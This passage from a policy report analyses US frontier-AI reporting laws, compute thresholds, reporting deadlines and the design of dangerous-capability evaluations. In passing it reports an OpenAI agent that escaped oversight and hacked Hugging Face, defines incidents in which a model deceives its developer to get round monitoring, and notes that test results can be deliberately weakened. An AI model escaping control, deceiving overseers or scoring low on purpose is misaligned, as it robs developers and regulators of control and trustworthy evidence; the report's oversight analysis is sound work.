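A large developer must also publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks. The framework must explain the thresholds at which it considers a model's capabilities dangerous, how it uses outside assessors, and how it protects unreleased weights. The developer must review the framework every year and, within 30 days of any material change, publish the new version and the reasons for the change. The state can fine a developer for breaking its own framework, which makes a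 promise there to run a particular evaluation enforceable but also gives cautious developers a reason to keep the framework vague.

SB 53 does not specify a test, pass mark or format. Its opening findings call for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", but the Act does little to standardise reporting beyond encouraging developers to match or exceed the best practice in their industry. Two large developers can therefore publish lawful summaries that officials could not compare.

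### What developers send to California

California's registry office is the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. Its page on the law, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, links to a secure portal that accepts summaries of risk from internal use and reports of critical safety incidents. Members of the public can also report incidents.

A model is in internal use when the developer's own staff and systems run it, whether or not the public can. A developer may use a new model for months to write code or do research before releasing it, and a model that evaded the company's oversight could do harm in that time. The transparency report is not due until release, so the summary of internal risks may be the state's only warning about a dangerous unreleased model.

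Large developers must send a summary of any such assessment every three months, or on another reasonable schedule if they inform the office in writing. Earlier versions of the bill would have made assessments of internal use public. Amendments made the summaries confidential and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

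Under this duty, a developer must summarise "any assessment", but no clause directly orders it to make one. The obligation to do so arises indirectly, because the framework must describe how the developer assesses risks from internal use, and the developer must follow its framework. SB 53 also does not specify what a summary must contain. A page of conclusions without scores, test setups or elicitation methods might satisfy the Act, which gives the Office of Emergency Services no express power to demand the underlying results. An official who wants them will have to rely on the developer's goodwill or on the attorney general, who alone can sue for penalties.

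Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Loss of control over a model or theft of its weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The committee's analysis shows that this narrow definition was deliberate, because amendments had limited some categories to incidents that result in actual harm.

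Nobody is known to have been physically hurt by the escape of the OpenAI agent that hacked Hugging Face, so under the wording of SB 53, OpenAI would have had to report the escape only if it met another part of the definition. The part most likely to apply requires the model to have deceived its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

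SB 53 allows for a future federal system, but only for incident reporting. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are at least as strict as California's. A developer that follows the designated federal rules then complies with the state's incident-reporting rules. SB 53 also does not apply where federal law overrides it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency.

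### The first year of SB 53

There is still little public evidence of how well the filings work. California has not published the number of internal-risk summaries it has received. Its first official report on incidents is due on 1 January 2027 and must be anonymised and aggregated. The Act requires no equivalent report on the summaries, so the public may never learn how many arrived or whether they contained any evaluation results.

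The fullest review so far is *Trust but Verify*, by Singer, Ziosi and others. It calls SB 53 a "critical first step" and notes that New York and Illinois have adopted similar laws. It also says California still has to settle basic matters, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how officials should sort the incident information they receive. The report recommends that California strengthen the organisations that evaluate models and ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

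Those are large gaps for a law meant to produce evidence. The report defends SB 53, much as McKernon and colleagues defend registration, as a way to gather evidence for later rules. That defence depends on the state receiving informative filings, which nobody outside the Office of Emergency Services can yet check. Some of the report's contributors have since moved to organisations with a direct interest in the law. Cuéllar, who co-wrote the 2023 registry proposal, is now at Anthropic, and Michael Chen is at the Office of Emergency Services.

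### New York

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act closely follows California's SB 53. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed the original version in December 2025 and an amended one on 27 March 2026. The law firm Davis Polk notes that she made her approval conditional on amendments that brought the Act closer to SB 53.

The amending bill, as introduced in the New York State Senate (2026), has almost the same rules as California's on published frameworks and transparency reports, including the summaries of risk assessments and their results. However, a Californian framework must describe how the developer "approaches" each subject, while a New York framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" it. A vague framework will therefore be harder to defend in New York, and a developer that wants one document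 for both states should write it to New York's standard.

The confidential filings go to a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services, and three rules differ from California's:

- A developer that wants to report on internal risks less often than every three months needs the office's agreement. In California it only has to give notice.
- Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, counted from when they determine that one has occurred or have enough facts for a reasonable belief that it has. The definition of an incident is the same as in California.
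- The office may share summaries of internal risk with other government bodies. California's Act expressly allows this for reports of incidents and for reports from whistleblowers, but does not mention the summaries.

New York bases its register of large developers on disclosure statements. N.Y. General Business Law's *Large frontier developer disclosure* requires each developer to keep its statement current and to pay its share of the office's costs. A statement lasts two years, but the developer must renew it sooner if ownership of the model changes or any of the information changes materially.

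Besides details of identity and ownership, the statement must contain "all the information required by the office". Officials could try to use that phrase to request a list of each developer's models, or even evaluation results. A developer would probably reply that the phrase covers only identity and ownership, since the legislature dealt with risk assessments elsewhere in the Act. For now, it is safer to assume that an official will have to link each company to its models and published results by hand.

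From January 2028, the office must publish an annual report with anonymised information about incidents, anything else it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, and recommended changes to the Act. This gives New York's officials more scope than California's to comment on the quality of what they receive.

### Illinois

Illinois passed the third state law, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026. It requires public transparency reports for new frontier models and places most of its duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Developers must also report significant safety incidents, and the Act creates confidential channels for employees with safety concerns, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises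 the Bar on Frontier AI*.

The main new requirement in the Illinois Act is an annual audit by an independent third party. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as an audit of the developer's compliance with the Act, so it does not repeat the developer's evaluations. Apart from the audits, the three state laws are very similar in scope and substance, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026).

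The duties in Illinois start in two stages. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives 1 January 2027 as the start date for the disclosure requirement and whistleblower protections, and 1 January 2028 for large developers' frameworks and audits. Most large developers will have a framework long before 2028, because California already requires one.

Davis Wright Tremaine also argues that the three laws together amount to a national standard, since the developers they cover operate throughout the country. This is probably right for published documents, since one framework and one system card, written to satisfy the strictest wording, should serve in all three states. The confidential filings are less uniform because each state has its own recipient and procedure. A developer with an incident to report should plan for New York's 72-hour deadline and file in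 the other states at the same time.

Supporters of this approach think disclosure should come before detailed rules. In the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than such rules can follow. The pace of change is a good reason not to write particular tests into a statute, but a weaker reason to leave out a common format, since a state could require every developer to describe its test setup and number of attempts without specifying which tests to run.

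### Voluntary testing by the federal government

The federal government can also obtain evaluation results by testing models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department, does this under agreements with developers. Its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, signed the first two, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024 and gained access to their major new models before and after public release. The Trump administration renamed the office in June 2025 and kept the agreements voluntary. A 2026 executive order added a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models.

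Under these arrangements, officials work with the model directly, whereas with a filing they depend on the developer's description of its own tests. But a company can refuse to take part, or withdraw, without breaking the law. Officials elsewhere in government should not assume that CAISI holds results for every frontier model, or that it has tested the version now on sale.

Congress has not filled the gap, and no binding federal rule has replaced the 2024 proposal. *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), from the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes the three state laws as a national framework that arose without federal action.

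### What the FRONTIER Act would add

The bill with the most detailed federal filing duties is H.R. 9925, the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act, or FRONTIER Act. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, introduced it. Developers would file with a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Their duties would increase with their revenue and spending on AI, which the bill uses to class them as ordinary, "large" or "very large".

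Section 4 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require the same basic documents as the state laws. Large developers would publish a framework, and every frontier developer would publish a transparency report by the time it released a new or substantially modified model. The report would have to include information on each assessment of catastrophic risk under the developer's framework, along with its results. The Act defines catastrophic risk more broadly than California does because it covers help with a cyber weapon, so the report would be more likely to include a test of whether a model helps human hackers.

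Several provisions would make the results easier for officials to use. The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days of enactment, and could also set the format of the reports. Developers would have to provide the summaries in machine-readable form to make their claims easier to check. If the Under Secretary used these powers well, every developer might have to state its test setup and elicitation effort in the same fields, which no American law now in force provides for. But the Under Secretary would not have to set a format, and machine-readable summaries would not help much if their scores could not be compared.

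The Under Secretary would receive the following from developers:

- **Full copies of redacted reports.** A developer that blacked out part of a published report would have to send the Under Secretary the complete version. Under the Californian and New York laws, it only has to keep that version for five years.
- **Reports on confidential releases.** A developer that released a model under secrecy obligations for security reasons could delay publication, but would have to give the Under Secretary the transparency report by the time of release.
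- **Summaries of risk from internal use.** Large developers would send these every three months, or on another schedule that the Under Secretary accepted.
- **Incident reports.** Developers would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. Any loss of control over a frontier model would count, even if nobody was hurt, so an escape like the one that led to the Hugging Face attack would be much harder to leave out.
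- **Disclosure statements.** A large developer could not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current statement of its identity, offices, owners and contacts. It would renew the statement every year and pay a fee.

The Under Secretary would publish a list of the large developers that had filed disclosure statements. This would be the first federal register in the field, but like New York's, it would list companies rather than models, and nothing in the disclosure statement identifies a model. Apart from the confidential copies, the evaluation results would remain in reports on the developers' websites, and a registry office would have to build its own index to connect them.

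A developer that failed to publish or send a required report could face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and each further day would count as a new violation. Operating without a disclosure statement, or putting false information in one, would carry a penalty of $10,000 a day.

Section 5 would also require very large developers to hire an independent verification organisation, a private assessor licensed by the Under Secretary. At least every six months, the assessor would report on whether the developer was keeping catastrophic risks acceptably low. It would send the report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, and the developer would then file its own post-assessment report.

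If an assessor delivered its report on 1 March, the developer would have until 15 March to tell the assessor what it was doing about the recommendations. The assessor would have seven days to give a signed opinion on whether those steps were adequate. By 31 March the developer would have to send the Under Secretary its framework, the assessor's main findings and concerns, and that opinion. The Under Secretary would then have the assessor's full report to compare with the developer's summary, and could spot a finding that the developer had softened.

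The table compares these filings with those in California and New York.

| Subject | California (in force) | New York (from January 2027) | FRONTIER Act (bill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results for a new model | Published summary from large developers | Published summary from large developers | Published report in machine-readable form |
| Risk from internal use | Every three months, or on a schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on a schedule the office accepts | Every three months, or on a schedule the Under Secretary accepts |
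| Critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Loss of control without injury | Reportable only on another ground | Reportable only on another ground | Reportable |
| Statement of identity and ownership | None | Every two years, or on a change | Every year, or on a change |
| Recipient of confidential filings | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |

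The FRONTIER Act would also displace much of the state legislation. Section 9 would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning disclosure about catastrophic risks (including evaluation results), outside audits, and incident reporting. Because the ban covers enforcement, it would probably largely override the laws of California, New York and Illinois, although their defenders could argue that the obligations in them are not "new". State attorneys general could still choose to receive the federal reports on incidents and internal risks, and could sue over violations of section 4.

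A state would lose its own filings, but in return its attorney general could see federal ones that covered more incidents and might follow a common format. Large developers would have at least a year after enactment to publish their first frameworks and file their first disclosure statements. The bill as introduced does not clearly keep state duties in force during that time, so Congress would need to clarify which duties apply in the interim to avoid a gap in reporting.

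LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. It records the bill's introduction on 23 July 2026 and its referral the same day to the House committees on Energy and Commerce and on Science, Space, and Technology. Congress had not enacted the bill by early December 2026. If the bill does not become law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

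## Deciding which models must be reported, and when

California's SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. California's threshold may soon change, because the state's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year afterwards, whether to change the definitions in SB 53. The department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page lists what it must consider, including whether a developer can tell in advance that the law will apply, how simple the decision is, and whether outsiders can verify it. These criteria are useful for judging any reporting trigger, but no trigger does well on all of them.

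### Training computation

A developer can estimate how much computation a model's training will take before training starts. A common rule of thumb is to multiply the number of parameters the model uses at each step by the number of tokens (short pieces of text) in its training data, and then by six. A model with 400 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens would need about 4.8 × 10^25 operations, plus whatever later training adds. Developers already use this figure to plan their chips and budgets, so applying a compute threshold takes them very little extra work.

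The threshold also covers some models needlessly. A developer with poor methods can use 10^26 operations to train a model that is weaker than a rival's smaller one. The number of covered models also grows as computing gets cheaper. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will pass 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. Many of them will be far behind the frontier by then.

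A compute threshold's more serious errors are the capable models it misses. When legislators drafted the EU's AI Act, pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns to predict text, took 90–99% of training computation, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*. Developers now rely much more on other methods, such as distillation, in which a model learns from another model's outputs. A small model can inherit much of a large model's ability this way and stay below the threshold, because the large model's computation often isn't counted. A team that fine-tunes a powerful model with public weights can also fall outside SB 53, which applies only to developers who themselves use, or intend to use, enough computation to pass its threshold.

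### Kaplan's figures and the 10^26 line

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Some of those models had advanced the frontier. If Kaplan counted the same training as the statutes do, the American threshold already excludes models it was meant to cover.

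The two counts appear to match on the most important point, which is that both include training after the original run. The count in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act covers the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from graded attempts at tasks. Anthropic clarified on social media that its figure also includes this later training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong.

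Anthropic's figure may differ from the statutory total for models that build on earlier ones. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, describes the figure as the computation for a single training run. The statutes count all the training behind a model, including its predecessor's. If a developer used 6 × 10^25 operations to train one version and another 5 × 10^25 to develop it into the next, each run would be below the threshold but the second model would be above it. An official should therefore ask for the cumulative total and a list of parent models. Neither statute expressly counts the computation used to generate training data with another model, so the official should ask for that separately.

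Even if the counts match exactly, "most" allows exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thinks that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, probably used more than 10^26 operations. One such model would make Anthropic a frontier developer, but SB 53 requires transparency reports only for frontier models. The developer can publish as much or as little as it likes about a model below the threshold.

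Nesov's comment also shows how hard it is for outsiders to verify the count. Nesov had earlier estimated that Anthropic's Opus 4 models used about 3 × 10^26 operations, then reworked the estimate after the disclosure, assuming the true figure was a quarter of that. An official with only public information could easily make the same mistake. Computing providers could help, since they know how many chips a customer rented and for how long. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* points out that SB 1047, a failed Californian bill, would have placed duties on these providers as well as on developers.

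The obvious remedy is a lower threshold, such as the 10^25 operations in Anthropic's draft federal bill, which matches the EU's figure. David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, objects that this would eventually cover much smaller startups, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that in November he put leading models at roughly 10^27 operations, 100 times the proposed threshold. Kaplan's disclosure weakens that comparison, because some models that advanced the frontier used less than 10^26 operations, and possibly no more than 10^25. But Sacks has a point about cost, and a lower threshold is reasonable only if most of the developers it adds have little to file.

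### A threshold that can only rise

The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House of Representatives bill, would make lower thresholds difficult to adopt. Section 3(f) would let the Under Secretary of Commerce raise the thresholds for computation, revenue and spending, but not reduce them. The Under Secretary would have to review them at least every two years and decide whether an increase was warranted. Any increase could not take effect until at least 180 days after publication.

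This restriction conflicts with the bill's own instructions. The Under Secretary must set each threshold to cover all the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and no others, taking account of "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency", which are a reason to lower the threshold.

The computation needed to reach a given capability falls severalfold each year, and possibly tenfold or more, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, which stresses that the estimates are very uncertain. If a model takes 10^26 operations to train today, an equally capable model would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years if the requirement fell threefold each year, or 10^24 if it fell tenfold. At either rate, developers could train models as capable as today's frontier models while staying well below the threshold before the first compulsory review was due.

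Raising the threshold can also make sense, because more models cross a fixed threshold as training runs grow, and an office with a small staff may want to drop those that have become ordinary. The ban on lowering it also assures small companies that an official cannot extend the law to them. But if the threshold were too high, only Congress could lower it, and the states could not fill the gap if section 9 of the bill barred them from imposing similar duties. The bill could instead allow changes in both directions, with the same 180 days' notice to give companies time to adapt.

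### The developer's size and spending

To decide which developers are large or very large, the FRONTIER Act adds up revenue and AI spending for the developer and its affiliates over the previous 36 months. A developer must pass both tests for a class:

| Class | Gross revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months |
|---|---|---|
| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion |
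| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion |

Because the amounts cover three years, a developer would count as large while averaging only $17 million a year in revenue and $334 million in spending. The calculation is repeated on the first day of each month, so a fast-growing company could become large in the middle of a year. It would then have at least 90 days to publish its framework and file its disclosure statement.

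Revenue is easy to verify from company accounts, but AI spending takes more judgement. The bill counts money spent on development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security and evaluation, however the company treats it for accounting or tax purposes. The definition includes no method for dividing the cost of a data centre used both to train models and to serve customers.

The revenue requirement creates a serious gap. A startup that raised and spent $3 billion but sold nothing would not count as large, even if it had trained one of the world's most capable models. It would not have to send the government summaries of risks from internal use, even though a company with no product only uses its models internally. If it later released a model, it would have to produce a transparency report, but the report would only have to cover assessments made under a framework that the startup is not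 required to have. California's test, revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, leaves the same gap.

A test based on spending alone would close this gap. Michigan's House Bill 4668 would cover any company that had spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model, according to the Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*. The bill has no compute threshold, so it would also cover companies whose best model is years behind the frontier. A developer's size is a sensible basis for deciding how much paperwork it can handle, but a poor guide to whether its models are dangerous.

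### Measured capability

A capability trigger would target the danger directly by requiring a report on any model that can, for instance, break into a well-defended network without help. But a developer has to test a model to learn whether the trigger applies, so thorough testers will discover a duty to file that careless ones may miss. A developer that wants to avoid filing can also put less effort into eliciting the capability. And nobody can apply the trigger before the model is trained.

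The FRONTIER Act has a small version of this problem. It would require a new transparency report for a "substantial modification", defined as a significant change in how a model is deployed that makes a risk assessment necessary. The developer would therefore have to judge the risk of a change to decide whether it must assess that risk. The Under Secretary would have 180 days after enactment to write clearer criteria.

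A general measure of ability would cost less than a full set of dangerous-capability tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines many benchmarks into a single numerical scale for both models and benchmarks, so researchers can compare two models that were tested on different benchmarks. A registry office could require a report on any model above a certain point on such a scale.

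Pretraining loss is available even earlier. It measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning, and researchers use it to forecast how strong the model will be. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that developers adopt common limits based partly on loss and not cross them until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as the basis for a limit. Because it is measured before reinforcement learning, loss leaves out everything a model gains from that training, which can include its skill at writing code. The registry office would also have to supply the text used to measure loss, because losses on different texts are not comparable.

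### A cheap test first

A registry can avoid most of the circularity by splitting the decision into two steps. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends that regulators update compute thresholds and complement them with other metrics. McKernon and colleagues wanted the bar for their registry to be above the models already on the market but low enough to include the next generation. The following procedure would combine these ideas:

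1. **Short notice.** A developer notifies the office when it plans to use more than 10^25 operations, counting earlier versions, or to build a model by distilling or further training a registered one. The notice gives the expected computation, the parent models and the planned dates.
2. **Screening test.** When the model is ready, the developer runs a short automated test that the office has chosen. The office fixes the tools, the number of attempts and the computing budget, and receives the raw output.
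3. **Full report.** The developer files a full evaluation report if the model reaches the screening mark. It also files one if the model used more than 10^26 operations, whatever the score, which limits the reward for a deliberately poor result.

Testing all 306 models in Kumar and Manning's upper forecast for 20 working days each, the minimum that the EU's Code suggests for most risks, would take 6,120 working days. If each model instead took a two-day screening test and a quarter went on to the full assessment, the total would be roughly 2,150 working days.

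The screening mark should err toward including too many models, because a false alarm takes up a few weeks of a developer's time, while a miss leaves the office with no results. One part of the mark should move with the best registered models, so that it stays current without new legislation. With that part alone, a model that was alarming last year would drop out as soon as its rivals improved, even though it would be no less dangerous. The mark therefore also needs a fixed part, set at a level where earlier models already required special safeguards.

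The table compares the triggers.

| Trigger | Cost to apply | Models covered needlessly | Models missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | Very low | Large models built with poor or old methods | Efficient models and those distilled from larger ones |
| Revenue and spending | Low, though AI spending is hard to isolate | Weak models from rich companies | Strong models from companies without sales |
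| Measured capability | High, since every candidate needs tests | Models that do well on benchmarks but pose little danger | Models with weak tests or none |
| Notice and screening test | Low for most models | Models just above the screening mark | Models with a narrow, dangerous skill outside the test |

### When the report is due

A report at the end of training would give the government the earliest warning about a finished model. But training has no clear end, because developers often continue with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning for months. They also may not have run their slower tests yet, so a short notice and the screening result are probably all an office can usefully demand at this stage.

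A report before internal use would cover the period when a developer's staff and automated agents already rely on the model. A rule tied only to release would miss models that stay internal. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) describes a model, disclosed in August 2026, that was somewhat more capable than Anthropic's Mythos 5 and that the company meant to keep for internal use only. Kaplan's charts include three more internal models, from August, September and November, that were still unreleased on 5 December. The November model scored well above Anthropic's best public model, according to 机器之心.

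Developers would object that they test unfinished versions every day and cannot file a report on each. The law could tie the deadline to a clearer event, such as the first time anyone outside the training and testing teams uses the model, or the first time the model can change the company's own code. An early report would contain commercial secrets, so the office would need strong security before it asked for one.

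A report due at release is the easiest to enforce because everyone can see the date. It can also include tests of the safeguards that the public will encounter, which may not exist earlier. Under the FRONTIER Act, giving a third party access to a model does not count as deployment if the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model, so outside testers can use it before the report is due.

Updates can make a report out of date within weeks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 appeared in February, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 was out by 28 May. The later card concludes that Opus 4.8 did not advance the frontier beyond Anthropic's most capable model. A short filing might be enough for such an update if it included the comparison behind that conclusion. McKernon and colleagues would also let developers group models into families and maintain entries only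 for the most capable model on each important measure.

Anthropic corrected the Opus 4.6 card several times in February, once to change a score from 70.7% to 70.6%. An office should have a simple way to accept such corrections and should keep them separate from reports on changed models, so that officials don't mistake a corrected figure for a change in the model.

A fixed calendar helps with small changes that no single rule would cover and makes the workload predictable, but it can delay reports. California's quarterly summaries of internal risk, for example, can reach the state almost three months after staff start using a model. The state is now considering closer oversight, and the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) recommends independent testing throughout training, development and deployment.

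### One model under five rules

In this example, a developer finishes training a model on 10 January 2027. On 20 January its staff begin using the model to write code and run experiments. On 1 June it releases the model to the public. On 15 July it replaces the model with a version that has had more training and is better at hacking. On 20 September it adds a feature that lets the model work unattended for days. For each of the five rules, the table shows the latest results the registry office would hold on each date if that rule were the only one in the law and the developer filed each report on the day it was due.

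| Date | End of training | Before internal use | Before release | After a substantial change | Every quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 January: training ends | Early results | None | None | None | None |
| 20 January: internal use begins | Early results | Internal version | None | None | None |
| 31 March: quarter ends | Early results | Internal version | None | None | Internal version |
| 1 June: public release | Early results | Internal version | Released version | None | Internal version |
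| 30 June: quarter ends | Early results | Internal version | Released version | None | Released version |
| 15 July: retrained version | Early results | Internal version | Released version | Retrained version | Released version |
| 20 September: unattended work | Early results | Internal version | Released version | Version with the new feature | Released version |
| 30 September: quarter ends | Early results | Internal version | Released version | Version with the new feature | Version with the new feature |

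With a release rule alone, the office would know nothing about the model during its 132 days of internal use. From 15 July, the results it then held would understate the model's hacking ability. A quarterly rule would reveal the improvement 77 days late. The rule on changes would give the best information about the updates, but only if the developer agreed that both were substantial. The new feature should count, because the FRONTIER Act gives added features as an example. The retraining is less certain to count, because the bill's definition concerns changes in how a model is deployed and does not mention its weights.

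A sensible law would require a report before a developer uses a model internally and a fuller one at release. It would also require a new report whenever the developer retrains the model beyond a set amount or gives it greater freedom to act. A confirmation every six months would then be enough to catch smaller changes.

The choice of threshold can still make all of these dates ineffective. Suppose the developer used 9 × 10^25 operations for the original model and another 1.5 × 10^25 for the retrained version. The total passes 10^26 only on 15 July. Under SB 53, the developer would owe neither a spring summary of the risks from the model's internal use nor a June transparency report. Its first transparency report would be due with the July update, almost six months after its staff began using the model and six weeks after the public did.

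## Choosing which evaluations to ask for

Once a law covers a model, the registry office has to decide which test results it wants. A result is worth asking for only if it could change what the government does; otherwise the test wastes the developer's time and the government's. Depending on the result, officials might insist on stronger safeguards, delay a release, send in their own testers or warn the organisations most at risk.

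Zero Energy, the simulated company network that two OpenAI models broke into, passes this check. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the result by saying organisations must reassess their resilience now (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

### How far a result should move an official

Suppose officials think there is a 20% chance that a new model has some dangerous ability. They can ask for a weak test, which detects the ability in 60% of models that have it, or a strong test, which detects it in 95%. Both tests raise a false alarm for 5% of models that lack the ability.

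Out of 1,000 such models, 200 have the ability and 800 do not. The weak test misses 80 of the 200 and correctly clears 760 of the 800. So 840 models pass, and 80 of them (about 9.5%) are dangerous. The strong test misses only 10 and clears the same 760, so about 1.3% of the models that pass it are dangerous. In general, if p is the probability before the test, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the probability after a negative result is:

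p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

The quality of the test matters much less when the result is positive. A positive result raises the probability to 75% with the weak test and to about 83% with the strong one. An official can therefore take a positive result from a weak test fairly seriously, but should find little reassurance in a negative one.

Whether the weak test is good enough depends on the decision. Suppose the government would demand special safeguards for any model with more than a 5% chance of having the ability. The weak test cannot affect that decision, because the probability is 20% before the test and either 9.5% after a pass or 75% after an alarm. With these figures, a test has to catch the ability more than 80% of the time before a pass brings the probability below 5%. But if the government would block a release only when the probability is above 50%, an alarm from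 either test would be enough. The office should therefore list the decisions it might make before choosing which tests to ask for.

Two weak tests can replace a strong one if they fail for unrelated reasons. A model that passed both would then have about a 4% chance of having the ability being tested. If the model had the same poor tools in both tests, the second pass would add almost no evidence, so asking for two different methods usually makes more sense than asking for two similar benchmarks.

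Nobody knows the detection rate of most AI tests, because too few models are already known to have dangerous abilities. Officials have to estimate it from how much effort went into elicitation and what the test found in earlier models. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological abilities, recommends stating which results would "rule in" or "rule out" an ability of concern. Officials can at least ask developers to commit to these results in advance. If a developer can't name any score that would rule the ability out, its test can only show that the ability is present, and officials should not be reassured by a low score.

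The number of attempts also matters. A model that fails 30 times out of 30 may still have a true success rate of up to about 9.5%, at the usual 95% confidence level. (This matches the earlier 9.5%, the chance that a model has the ability at all, only by coincidence.) At that rate, an attacker with ten tries would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. To bring the upper limit below 1%, the testers would need 299 failures in a row.

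An office also learns little about other tasks from 30 failures on one task. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, gives an example in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. An agent built on GPT-5 attempted tasks that took human experts between 90 minutes and three hours. It always succeeded at about a third of them, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. An office limited to 30 attempts will usually learn more from 30 different tasks than from one task repeated 30 times.

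### Four methods compared

Most evaluations of dangerous abilities use one of four methods. They differ most in how much reassurance a good result can give.

| Method | What testers do | What a worrying result establishes | What a reassuring result establishes | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question benchmark | Put a fixed set of questions with known answers to the model | The model has the knowledge, though a user may still be unable to apply it | The model probably lacks the knowledge, if the questions are basic and elicitation was good | Low: hours of computing |
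| Long agent task | Give the model tools and a goal that a computer can check | The model can do this task unaided | Little, unless the testers tried hard and used many tasks | Low to run, high to build |
| Human uplift study | Compare people who have the model with people who don't | The model helps real people | Little, unless many people took part | High: weeks or months of people's time |
| Red-teaming | Have experts attack the model in any way they like | The weakness exists | These experts did not find one in the time they had | Medium to high: expert time |

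Question benchmarks are the natural place to start because they cost little to run and can sometimes make further testing unnecessary. If a model cannot answer basic questions about growing a virus, there is little point in recruiting volunteers to see whether it helps them grow one.

### Biological and chemical weapons

Developers test for these abilities mainly with question benchmarks, along with red-teaming and occasional uplift studies. Two widely used benchmarks are ProtocolQA, which has questions about faulty laboratory procedures, and the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical problems in virus research. McCaslin and colleagues describe how OpenAI made ProtocolQA harder and more realistic for its o3 model by changing its format from multiple choice to written answers.

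A low score on a basic benchmark is useful evidence that a model can give a novice little help. A high score means that the model knows what an expert knows, but the novice still has to obtain materials and do delicate physical work. The benchmarks are also close to saturated, which means that the best models score too high for the test to distinguish between them. By 2025, leading models were outscoring expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Another high score from a leading developer would not change what a government does, because several developers already apply extra safeguards on the assumption that their models might help a novice. For a new developer or a smaller model, an afternoon of testing on the same benchmark could still be enough to show that the model can give a novice little help.

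An uplift study tests more directly whether a model helps people cause harm. Anthropic ran a controlled trial for its Claude 4 models that measured how much they helped people acquire and plan biological weapons. A large effect in a trial like this is strong evidence of danger, but a small trial that finds no effect proves very little. If 20 novices worked with a model and 20 without it, and the model tripled the true success rate from 10% to 30%, the trial would fail to detect the effect more than half the time. By the measure used earlier, this trial is weaker than the test already described as weak. An office should ask for an uplift study only if it is large enough to detect an effect that matters and the answer is still in doubt.

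### Cyberattack

Cyber tests include short hacking challenges and whole simulated networks, known as cyber ranges. Models can now solve many of the challenges, though GPT-6 Astra still failed the hardest ones in Irregular's tests.

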